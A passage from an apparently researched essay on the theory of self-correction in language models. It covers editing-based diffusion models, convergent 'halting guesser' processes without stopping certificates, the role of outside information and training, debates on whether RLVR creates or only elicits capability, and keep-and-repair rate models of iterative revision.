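A second experiment did vary the size of the problem. The task was to separate two points in a network by removing as few connections as possible. The researchers trained an any-process model to edit the network and an appending model to list the same edits. On networks of four, five and six points, the appending model was right 90.32, 43.04 and 0.30 per cent of the time, while the editing model stayed above 99.9 per cent up to ten points. But this problem is in P, so an appending model can in principle solve it in polynomially many steps. The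 appending model also had to learn from much longer texts, averaging 2,083 tokens for six points against 114 for the editing model. The result is good evidence that editing makes this kind of procedure easier to learn.

The third test, on whether a string has an odd number of 1s, supports the same reading. An any-process model with about 200 parameters learned from four examples to delete 0s and pairs of 1s until at most a single 1 remained. It then gave the right answer on all 1,000 test strings of various lengths. Appending models trained on up to 10,000 examples failed on strings longer than those in their training data. This problem is in TC⁰, so even a single pass has enough power to solve it in principle, and the editing model's advantage was that its method was simpler to learn.

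### Lookahead Editing

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues applied the idea of rewriting to much larger language models. They begin by comparing masked diffusion theoretically with uniform diffusion, in which the model may replace any token with any other at every pass. According to their theorems, uniform diffusion can do more than masked diffusion, but it is harder to train because the model has to learn when to change a token as well as what to change it to.

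The theorems show that a masked model which takes about log n steps and works on blocks of constant size can solve only problems in TC⁰, while a uniform model which takes polynomially many steps can solve every problem in NC¹, even if it has only one token to rewrite. The proof of the second result uses the cups example. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that any problem in NC¹ can be reduced to a list of shuffles of five objects, where each shuffle depends on one bit of the input. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so one token with 120 possible values can record the current order. At each step, the model reads a bit, applies the corresponding shuffle and replaces the token. An outside signal tells the model which bit to read and which two shuffles to choose between at each step.

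This comparison gives one model many more steps than the other. According to the survey, an appending transformer with polynomially many steps can solve every problem in P, which contains NC¹. Given the same signal, an appending model could also follow the same procedure by writing each new order of the cups after the last and reading only the most recent one. The theorems show that a rewriting model can work with a tiny workspace, but not that it can solve more problems than an appending model in the same number of steps.

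They also don't cover Lookahead Editing, which is a compromise between the two kinds of diffusion. The model keeps a draft of the tokens to come and may rewrite it freely. After a few passes over the draft, it permanently commits the tokens it is most confident about. The researchers trained it on an ordinary masked model's drafts, which contained both correct and incorrect tokens, and rewarded it for predicting the correct text. That way it could learn which parts of a draft to keep and which to replace.

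The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, once with Lookahead Editing and once with standard masked diffusion, using the same data. They tested the resulting models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Lookahead Editing raised the average score from 45.4 to 56.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.8 to 68.5 for Qwen3-8B.

Most of the gain doesn't seem to come from repeated rewriting, at least on the two benchmarks for which the researchers varied the number of lookahead passes. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the larger model solved seven (23.3 per cent) after standard training, ten (33.3 per cent) with Lookahead Editing but no lookahead passes, and twelve (40.0 per cent) with two passes. On HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, the corresponding scores were 74.4, 81.7 and 84.1 per cent. Even without lookahead passes,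 the model can see its latest draft when it commits tokens, so some of the gain with no passes may come from correcting that draft.

On AIME 2025, two extra passes also cut the model's speed from 44 tokens per second to 16, and three or four lowered its accuracy. Two extra passes for each committed step multiply the total work by a constant, so they can't turn a logarithmic number of steps into a polynomial one.

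## Whether an answer that is right only in the limit can be used

The halting guesser eventually gives the right answer for every program, but someone who needs an answer today has to use its current guess. The first two positions agree about the theorems but disagree about whether an answer is worth anything if nobody can tell that it is final. A stopping certificate, a computable sign that the current answer is correct, would make the answers usable, but it would also remove the extra power.

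### Why a stopping certificate removes the extra power

Take a convergent revision process g, where g(x, s) is its answer to input x in round s. Suppose that a program R stops on every input x and names a round in which the answer to x is correct. A short proof in Lu's paper shows that the problem was then decidable all along:

1. Given x, run R, and call the round it names t.
2. Compute g(x, t), which takes a finite amount of work.
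3. Print that answer and stop. R always names a round with a correct answer, so this program always stops and is always right.

If the problem is undecidable, no such R exists. The proof also works when every program involved has access to the same oracle.

The proof doesn't require R to find the last change. If a process answers "yes" in round 1, "no" in round 2 and "yes" from round 3 onward, R may name round 1, since that answer matches the final one. R may also be a crude formula for how long to wait, as long as the wait is never too short. For the halting guesser, no such formula exists, because whatever waiting time a program computes, some programs halt later.

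Suppose two engineers run the guesser on the same n-character program, and one adds a line that stops the guesser after 10ⁿ rounds. Their screens show the same thing until then. The version with the added line is an ordinary program that always halts, but it gives wrong answers about programs that halt later. The other version's final answers solve the halting problem, but its output never indicates which answer is final.

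### Why no stopping rule works for every process

Lu shows that a designer cannot build a general tool that reads the code of any convergent process and works out when its answer will stop changing. This holds even if the tool only has to handle processes that change each answer at most once. The halting guesser is one of these processes, so the tool could work out when the guesser's answer was final, which would decide the halting problem.

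A self-referential argument shows how any particular tool U goes wrong. Build a process c that works against it:

1. On any input, c answers "no" while it runs U on c's own text and that input.
2. If U names a round t, c keeps answering "no" until round t has passed, and then switches to "yes" permanently.
3. The answer in round t is therefore "no" and the final answer is "yes", so U has named a bad round. If U never names a round, c answers "no" forever, and U has failed to stop.

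If U names a round for every input, c's final answer is always "yes", which a one-line program could give. So the difficulty isn't confined to undecidable problems. A general tool can be wrong about when a process reaches its final answer even if that answer is trivial to compute.

Many practical loops stop once the answer has stayed the same for several rounds. Such a rule is itself a program, so it fails for some processes. But as Lu points out, it may be reliable for a restricted family of processes, since the theorem only rules out a program that works for all of them.

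### Kelly's comparison with science

The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks that we don't require proof that a scientific inquiry has reached the truth, and that we shouldn't always require proof that a computation has reached its final answer. David Hume's problem of induction is that no number of past observations guarantees what the next one will be. *Uncomputability* (Kelly, 2003) describes a familiar response, which is to see inquiry as a process that converges to the truth "without halting or announcing for sure" that it has arrived. Kelly recommends the same attitude to uncomputable problems.

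The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) has an example that matches the halting guesser almost exactly. An ornithologist examines ravens one at a time to learn whether all are black. Under a bold method, the ornithologist answers "all black" after the first black raven and changes the answer only if a raven of another colour turns up. Under a sceptical method, the ornithologist asserts only what the evidence proves. If every raven is black, the bold method gives the right answer from the start, while the sceptical method never gives one. The bold method settles on the truth in every case, but, in a phrase the entry takes from William James, "no bell tolls" to signal that it has.

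If we replace each black raven with a step at which a program has not yet halted, the bold method becomes the halting guesser. On a university web page, Kelly points out that a cursor may blink for an hour and the answer may still appear in the next second. The main difference is that evidence about ravens comes from the world, while anyone can produce evidence about a program by running it.

*Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) traces this way of judging methods of inference to the philosopher C. S. Peirce and calls it convergentism. The link with computation wasn't new either. A reviewer of *Uncomputability* (2004), the journal version of the paper, wrote that it would not surprise computability theorists, and quoted Kelly's acknowledgement of Putnam and Gold.

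Kelly's comparison shows that an uncertified answer can be useful. Suppose a company has to decide every morning whether to keep a server free for the output of some long-running program. If it follows the halting guesser, it will decide wrongly on only finitely many mornings, whatever the long-running program does, whereas if it follows another program that stops with a wrong answer, it will decide wrongly every morning from then on. So convergence is useful for a decision that people can keep revisiting. It is much less useful for a one-time decision, such as whether to launch a rocket, because only the answer on the day matters, and a halting program could have supplied that.

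The philosopher Wesley Salmon complained in 1967 that convergence results don't constrain what scientists do in the short run. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, accepts that convergence alone is too weak. For example, a variant of the halting guesser could print "halts" for the first billion rounds, whatever it observes, and then behave normally. It would still converge to the right answer every time, so convergence gives no reason to prefer the original.

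Kelly's remedy is to prefer methods that reverse their opinion as few times as possible before they reach the truth. The original guesser changes its answer at most once. If a program halts at step two billion, the variant changes from "halts" to "does not halt" and back again. The remedy therefore favours the original and, more generally, keeping the simplest answer until something refutes it. But it gives no measure of how far to trust that answer, and the guesser's "does not halt" may still be wrong after a trillion rounds.

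For some questions, no finite amount of evidence can prove either answer. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, an inquirer knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of sightings refutes either hypothesis, because the sightings that don't fit could be the exceptions. An inquirer who gave up a hypothesis only when the evidence contradicted it could therefore keep a false one forever. A better method is to switch whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far have the other colour, which leads to the right answer after finitely many switches. A self-correcting system that revises only when it finds a contradiction could keep a wrong answer forever for the same reason.

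### Learning to generate language without a signal

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a learner that can succeed without ever being told whether its answers are correct. In the paper, a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually revealing all of them. After each string, the learner must produce a new string from the same language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is correct and new.

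Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every list of candidates, even an infinite one, as long as it can check whether a string belongs to a candidate. This is surprising because Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that naming the right language is impossible for many simple lists.

A simplified version of one of their examples uses numbers instead of strings. The candidates are the set of all whole numbers, including negatives, and every set that contains some number and everything above it. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and above". It then lists −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and above", and so on. The learner has to make each of these guesses eventually, because each might be the true answer. If the game goes on forever, the true answer is "all whole numbers", and the learner has changed its mind infinitely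 often. Yet it could have generated correct numbers from the start by adding one to the largest number seen so far.

For harder lists, the algorithm keeps refining a series of provisional languages, possibly without end. Its output becomes reliable at some point, but the algorithm can't detect when. It may also end up producing strings from an increasingly narrow part of the language. This isn't intrinsic self-correction, because the algorithm receives new examples throughout. But it shows that a process can become permanently reliable without detecting when, and that its users can still benefit, because each correct string is useful by itself.

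Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that when the list of candidates is finite, there is a number of examples, fixed in advance, after which the learner can generate correctly forever. That number would serve as a stopping certificate if the learner could compute it. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, November 2026) examines when the learner can do so.

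For context-free languages, the kind that grammars with nested phrases can describe, no program can compute an upper bound on the number of examples a learner needs. Butoi and Cotterell credit the basic result to a 2026 paper by Arenas and others, who reduced the halting problem to it. Given a program that halts after t steps, one can write two grammars that have exactly 2ᵗ strings in common. An adversary can reveal those shared strings first, and until a different string appears, the learner can't know which of the two languages the adversary picked. It therefore needs 2ᵗ + 1 examples to be safe. A program that computed an upper bound on this number would also give an upper bound on t, and running the original program for that long would show whether it halts.

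Butoi and Cotterell show that the bound stays uncomputable when some of the examples are wrong, when the learner has to continue a given opening, and when it may ask a limited number of questions about which strings belong to the language. The bound exists in each case, but no general method can find it.

Simpler languages have computable bounds, but the bounds aren't always useful. For two candidates over a two-letter alphabet, each recognized by a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) with ten states, the general formula gives an upper bound of 2¹⁰⁰ examples, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to process. Butoi and Cotterell also study automata that can never return to a state once they have left it. For two of these with ten states each, knowing this extra structure lowers the bound to 2¹⁹, or 524,288 examples, which a computer could process.

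### An experiment on when to stop

Lu compared several stopping rules in a simulation, where one can calculate exactly how good each decision to stop was. A learner has to learn a hidden rule from a teacher who always answers correctly, and then decide when it can do without the teacher. Each input is a string of d bits. The hidden rule selects some of the positions, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. For example, if the rule selects the first and third of three positions, the answer is "yes" for 110 and "no" for 101.

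A share ρ of the inputs is drawn from all possible strings, and the rest come from a restricted family containing a quarter of them. The learner has no information about this division. For each of three values of ρ, Lu ran 600 trials, 200 each for strings of 8, 12 and 16 bits.

One of the stopping rules resembles common practice. After every d/2 answers from the teacher, the learner updates its rule and predicts the answers for 128 other inputs. It stops consulting the teacher once these predictions have stayed the same in two successive comparisons. The learner ended with an error rate above 2 per cent in 193 of the 600 trials when ρ was 0.1, but in only four when ρ was 1 or 0.01.

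The reason is that four different rules agree on every string in the restricted family. A learner that has settled on one of the wrong rules is right about the whole family, and its predictions look stable, but it is wrong about half of the inputs drawn from all the strings. Its error rate is 5 per cent when ρ is 0.1. When ρ is 0.01, the rate is 0.5 per cent, low enough that the trial counts as a success despite the wrong rule. When ρ is 1, the teacher's answers cover all kinds of string and soon expose the mistake.

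Another stopping rule used knowledge of the problem's structure. The learner asked the teacher about the d strings that contain a single 1. Each answer reveals whether the hidden rule selects the position of that 1, so 16 answers are enough to determine the correct answer for all 65,536 strings of 16 bits. This learner was exactly right in every trial. It needed 12 answers on average, while the learner that waited for stable predictions used about 27 when ρ was 0.1.

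A third method certified a weaker claim, that the rule's error rate was at most 2 per cent. The learner tested its current rule on 252 fresh inputs and dismissed the teacher only if it got them all right. A rule with an error rate above 2 per cent would pass such a test less than once in 160 attempts, and the learner had at most eight attempts. In 1,800 trials, it never dismissed the teacher while its error rate was above 2 per cent. But when ρ was 0.1, it used more than a thousand of the teacher's answers on average, and in 12 per cent of trials it never dismissed the teacher at all. The test also gives no guarantee for inputs from a different source.

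The simulation didn't include a language model, and the figure of 193 depends on the chosen mix of inputs and the 2 per cent threshold, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems stop too early. The simulation shows that stable answers can mislead when the cases that would change them are rare.

A program can't in general discover the structural knowledge on its own. Lu proves this even for rules that depend on a single feature, meaning a bit that some program computes from the input. Suppose the feature is 1 on input n if a program p halts at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise. If p never halts, the feature is always 0 and the learner has nothing to ask. If p halts, the learner needs the teacher's answer for the one input where the feature is 1. So determining whether there is anything left to ask is as hard as determining whether p halts.

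### How the claims changed between versions

The November 2026 version of Lu's paper, which first appeared in May, centres on these results on stopping. An early version focused instead on describing self-correction that converges as computation at the level of the jump, and on presenting training as the main way outside guidance becomes part of a successor system in a higher layer.

The November version claims less on both points. It stresses that many convergent processes settle on answers that were decidable anyway. It also proves that storing a finite set of training answers in a finished model can't by itself move the model into a higher layer, because an ordinary program could contain the same answers as text. The early version only conjectured the general rule for three or more nested limits. Lu later derived it from the classical limit lemma, which made the account of nested limits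 firmer but less original.

Neither version claims that real AI systems reach these higher levels, but the early version is easier to cite as support for the idea that retraining lifts a model to a higher level. The later version removes most of that support.

### Proofs that certify themselves

Mathematical proof is the clearest case in which a check can establish that no more revision is needed. A system can draft a proof, submit it to a checker such as Lean, and use the error messages to try again. It may fail a thousand times without any indication of how close it is. But the checker applies fixed rules to each draft and finishes in a finite time. Once it accepts a draft, the system can stop, and nobody has to trust the process that found the proof.

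In Lu's own work, for example, Lean has checked a finished proof that no program can compute a bound on when the answers of a certain process settle, though the process changes each answer at most once. So some processes can have no stopping certificate. The check covers only the statement as written in Lean's language, and people still have to judge whether that statement matches the theorem in the paper. Lu also lists parts of the paper that Lean has not yet checked, including the limit lemma.

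The search can certify only that a proof exists. If a conjecture has no proof, the search goes on forever, and its provisional answer of "no proof" is never certified. The system could also search for a disproof and stop when it finds either one. But in the usual formal systems of mathematics, some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so the double search doesn't always stop.

Finding a proof in this way therefore doesn't require the extra power of convergent revision. A successful search is an ordinary computation that halted, and the closure argument applies to it however many corrections it took. The extra power concerns cases where no proof is ever found, and in those cases the user receives no certificate.

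### The objection that real machines are finite

The theorems don't strictly apply to physical computers, which have limited memory and don't run forever. A deterministic machine with b bits of memory and no further input must repeat a state within 2ᵇ steps, so waiting that long is a valid stopping rule.

That rule is rarely useful. For a machine with only 300 bits of memory, 2³⁰⁰ steps at a billion per second would take more than 10⁷³ years. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology*, which describes Kelly's research programme, compares induction to sucking in an endless noodle and the halting problem to a jawbreaker that fits in the mouth but never dissolves. On a finite machine the halting problem can eventually be settled, but the answer may take far longer than a human lifetime.

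Finiteness is also an obstacle to settling the matter by testing. Lu proves that any finite record of yes-or-no answers is consistent with both a decidable problem and one as hard as the halting problem.

For finite machines, then, the useful question is how much work it takes to produce a stopping certificate. In the experiment above, 16 well-chosen questions settled 65,536 inputs, but in general there may be no such shortcut. Deciding whether a program will halt within a given amount of memory is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, so unless P equals PSPACE, no method can always do it in polynomial time.

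## Whether outside information, not revision, makes the difference

Someone who knows the right answer can tell a system when to stop revising. Some early self-correction experiments accidentally included this help, and their gains depended on it. So when revision seems to give a system a new ability, that ability may come from outside information supplied during revision.

### What an outside source can add

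Lu makes this idea precise by treating the outside source as a second oracle. Suppose a system with oracle A also consults a source E, such as a teacher, a laboratory or a database. We can merge the two into one oracle, A ⊕ E, which answers any question that either one answers. Lu's resource-accounting theorem applies to revision processes that a program with access to A ⊕ E can carry out from start to finish. If such a process always stops with the right answer to some problem D, then D is in the layer of A ⊕ E. The proof reuses the simulation argument for a fixed system, except that the simulating program sends the system's questions to the merged oracle.

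If E is in A's layer, the merged oracle is too. Adding a calculator or a compiler therefore doesn't change the layer, although it may save a lot of time. If a process that stops can decide a problem outside A's layer, it must have used a source from outside that layer. The claim about outside information is therefore correct for systems that stop and deliver an answer, but it fails for convergent revision. The halting guesser receives only the program it is asked about, yet its final answers lie outside the layer of ordinary programs.

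Changing a system's code is different from changing what it can consult. An agent that forwards every question to E and repeats the reply can decide whatever E decides. If engineers connect it to a stronger source, its layer rises even though its code stays the same. Another agent might rewrite itself into a much better program and still stay in the same layer.

The theorem applies equally whether help comes from a person, another model or an instrument, and nobody has shown that people can answer questions no program could. Help can also come before the system starts work, from whoever chose its task or wrote its stopping rule. A model that no longer uses a teacher still depends on what it learned from that teacher.

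### Situations that look the same

A person writes 0 or 1 on a card, hides it, and asks a system to name the number. If nothing the system can observe depends on the choice, it will do the same thing in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong. Lu proves a general version:

1. Take two situations that give the system the same observations but require different answers. The observations include everything in its memory.
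2. The system works out its answer from its observations, so it gives the same answer in both situations.
3. The required answers differ, so it is wrong in at least one.

More reflection doesn't help, because the system also computes its criticisms and new drafts from those observations, so they are the same in both cases. Choosing answers at random doesn't help much either, because a system that says "1" with probability 0.7 in both cases is right 70 per cent of the time in one and 30 per cent in the other.

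Conversely, if situations that look the same always require the same answer, a correct rule exists, although it may be impossible to compute.

The obstacle in the card case is a missing fact, which even a halting oracle would not supply. The halting problem is different because the text of a program determines whether it halts, but no method can work out the answer for every program.

In practice, the missing fact is often what someone wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and has decided whether to keep the old drafts, but hasn't told the agent. Rereading the request won't reveal that decision, but one truthful message from the user will, and the agent can then do the rest of the work alone. The agent doesn't need that message if an earlier email reveals the user's preference. It might also know that most people keep their drafts, and so guess well without being sure.

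Many problems, however, contain all the information needed to solve them. In the p, q and r puzzle, the three conditions determine which answers are correct, so a model needs no outside information to correct its first attempt. The argument about missing facts therefore gives no reason to expect self-correction to fail in mathematics or logic.

### Training as absorbed guidance

Training is the most familiar way to build outside information into a system. The early version of Lu's paper used a short theorem to connect training to layers. Suppose problem D is outside A's layer, but a system with oracle A can decide it with help from E. Engineers then build a successor with oracle B, which can decide D and everything in A's layer without consulting E separately. B is strictly stronger than A because B's layer also includes D. In that version, training was the main way to build such a successor.

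The later version's result about stored training answers also rules this out for parameters, because even a very large model's parameters are a finite string of digits that an ordinary program could contain. This is true wherever the digits came from, even if a halting oracle labelled every training example.

The two results are consistent. The early theorem describes what follows if a successor can decide D, and the later one shows that stored parameters alone never make this possible. If D is outside A's layer, the finished model must fail on infinitely many inputs, however well it learned the training examples. So if the finished model can decide D by itself, D was never outside that layer, and E was convenient but unnecessary.

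A successor can still reach a higher layer if it stays connected to E or receives an endless series of new parameters from outside. For example, it could receive a table for each length n listing which programs of n characters halt. Each table is finite, but no program can produce the whole series, so whatever supplies the tables counts as another oracle.

The early theorem therefore still holds for systems that keep access to an outside resource, but it gives no reason to think that retraining raises a model's layer. Training can still be described informally as absorbing guidance, and that description doesn't need layers. Once the user has said to keep the drafts, the agent can store that fact and act correctly where reflection alone would have failed. Stored information can fill in missing facts one by one, but it never changes the layer.

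It is hard to tell from test scores whether a model has absorbed a particular source of help. Lu gives the example of a model that gets 40 per cent of questions right alone and 70 per cent with a helper that corrects half of its errors. If an unrelated improvement raises the model's own score to 80 per cent, the score with the helper becomes 90. The helper then adds 10 points instead of 30, which looks as if the model had absorbed its help, even though the model learned nothing from it.

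### Why checking can help without new information

A system can have all the information it needs and still not have worked out the answer. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes, and finding them takes a series of trial divisions, while checking the guess 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The multiplication adds no outside information, since the number determines its factors, but it can show that a guess is wrong.

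In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined a generation-verification gap to measure this advantage. One model generates answers, and a verifier, which may be the same model, rates each one. The gap is how much the average quality of the answers rises when those with higher ratings are given more weight. For the gap to be positive, the answers must vary, since a verifier can't choose between identical ones, and the verifier's ratings must correlate at least weakly with quality.

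A model's checks need not be very accurate to improve its answers. Suppose a model is right 20 per cent of the time, and its checks accept 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones. If it keeps drafting until it accepts an answer, that answer will be right 43 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as a single draft. If its checks accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the extra drafts would not improve its accuracy.

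Agreement between drafts can also serve as a check. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that on three test datasets, the answer a model gave most often was right more often than a single answer. The most common answer can therefore provide a training signal without outside grading. This works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Otherwise, choosing the most common answer makes the error more consistent.

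In 2024, Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues formally described training on such signals, which they called sharpening. The model rates its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. The model can then produce in one attempt an answer that previously required writing many drafts and choosing among them. It learns from the results of its own computation, without outside guidance. Later papers study the gap on other kinds of task. *The Future of Facts* (2026), for example, covers factual questions.

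### Eliciting and creating capability

Sharpening makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call this elicitation. They reserve "creation" for training that brings new behaviour within reach, meaning that the model can produce it with a realistic amount of sampling and search. They need this practical standard because a language model gives almost every possible text a probability above zero, so strictly speaking, nearly everything is within its reach from the start.

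They illustrate the difference with a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training changes the original probability p₀(y) of an answer y to

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right 1 per cent of the time becomes right more than 99 per cent of the time. But if its chance of being right was 10⁻³⁰, multiplying by 22,000 leaves it with practically no chance. A dramatic rise in a test score may therefore be elicitation, and Li and Liu suggest testing for this by sampling the original model many times.

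Some answers are hard to reach because they depend on a long chain of unlikely steps. Training can bring these answers within reach, they argue, when it includes tools, rewards for intermediate steps, or search that keeps promising partial solutions. If these methods find nothing, the model needs new information or a different learning process. They don't think the name of the training method settles whether a model gains new abilities. Imitation can teach new abilities if the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning sometimes only amplifies old ones.

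The distinction's weakness is that it depends on a sampling budget. Someone who samples the original model 100 times will probably not find an answer with a probability of one in a thousand, but someone who samples it 10,000 times probably will. The same training run could therefore count as creation for the first person and elicitation for the second. Li and Liu accept that whether an answer is within reach depends on the budget, so a claim about creation is incomplete without a stated budget.

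### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach

Researchers have argued since 2025 about which of these describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts each problem several times, software marks the final answers right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The marks are external feedback because they depend on correct answers or tests that the model doesn't have, though each mark provides very little information.

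In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after RLVR. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

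Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond the limits of its base model. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, can. This fits the claim about outside information, since a worked solution contains far more information than a grade.

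Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They used another language model to judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and by this measure a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k they tried, up to 1,024. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the base model's success, though. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it could solve on one benchmark, and found valid reasoning for 24. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess seldom passes all the tests. Wen and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that RLVR makes correct reasoning more probable, but this would also be true if RLVR only elicited abilities the base model already had.

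Other studies confirm that RLVR can make a model lose solutions it could previously find. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that more questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can make the model settle on a wrong approach before it finds a right one.

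Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a net loss can hide real gains. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data in their experiment, pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

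They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR. This is weaker evidence, because the base model may already have been able to solve some of them. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, October 2026) offered a theorem to settle the matter. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies whose weights add up to 1, and training as a shift in those weights. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, then every shift that raises the average score makes some problem less likely to be solved. If we also assume that the base model's hardest problems depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained one at large k.

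Liu shows that the result can fail if one strategy is nearly as good as the specialists at everything. In an example with three problems, moving weight from two specialists to such a strategy leaves the success rate on one problem unchanged and raises it on the other two.

I don't think the theorem settles the dispute, because its conclusion that RLVR only moves along an existing frontier is largely built into its assumptions. The model fixes the list of strategies and each strategy's success rate on each problem, so training can't invent a strategy or improve one. The theorem does explain why reweighting alone tends to involve a tradeoff.

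Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined RLVR with a small number of worked solutions from a teacher. They point out that a common version of RLVR learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 32 or 256 attempts, trained the model on the teacher's solutions to them, and then applied RLVR. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. They also chose the training problems more carefully, so the comparison with ordinary RLVR doesn't show how much of the gain came from the teacher.

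Reinforcement learning can also extend the range of problems a model can solve without a teacher's solutions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The initial training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed.

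This controlled experiment is the best evidence that both sides are partly right, although its models had only 100 million parameters. Most of the other studies also used fairly small models, as Wen and colleagues note, so none of these results shows how far the abilities of the largest models could extend with much longer training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could apply its skills to word problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning could build on the simplest problems from the new setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when those simplest problems made up 1 per cent of the initial training data, but not when they made up 0.1 per cent or less.

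## What repeated self-correction does in tested language models

In 2023 Aman Madaan and others proposed Self-Refine, in which a model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it, as Li recounts in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026). Later that year Huang and colleagues found that the models of the time couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside help. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier work in which a prompted model's own feedback had helped on general tasks. It found that self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few tasks that suited it unusually well, such as those whose answers can be split into separate parts.

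These studies mostly compared total scores before and after revision, which doesn't show how many errors a model fixed or how many correct answers it broke. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school maths problems, and after one round of unaided revision it had 183 right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that GPT-4 could have repaired all nine of its errors and broken 17 correct answers, or repaired none and broken eight. The same scores could therefore come from a model that is excellent at finding its errors but also changes correct answers, or from one that can't find its errors at all.

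### The two-rate model

Researchers separate the two cases by comparing each answer before and after a revision. The keep rate, k, is the probability that a revision leaves a correct answer correct, and the repair rate, r, is the probability that it corrects a wrong answer. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these rates to predict accuracy over many rounds.

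Suppose a share a of the answers are correct now. After the next round, the correct answers are those the model kept and those it repaired:

next accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × r

Accuracy stops changing when the next value equals the current one. Calling that value a\* and solving a\* = a\*k + (1 − a\*)r gives

a\* = r / (1 − k + r)

Subtracting a\* from both sides of the first equation shows how fast accuracy gets there:

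next accuracy − a\* = (k − r) × (a − a\*)

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance by k − r. If k − r is 0.5, the distance halves every round. The starting accuracy affects the initial distance but not the accuracy that the process approaches.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer 100 puzzles and revise each answer once. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. Of the model's 59 correct first answers, 47 stayed correct and 12 became wrong. Of its 41 wrong first answers, 27 became correct and 14 stayed wrong. Accuracy rose from 59 to 74 per cent.

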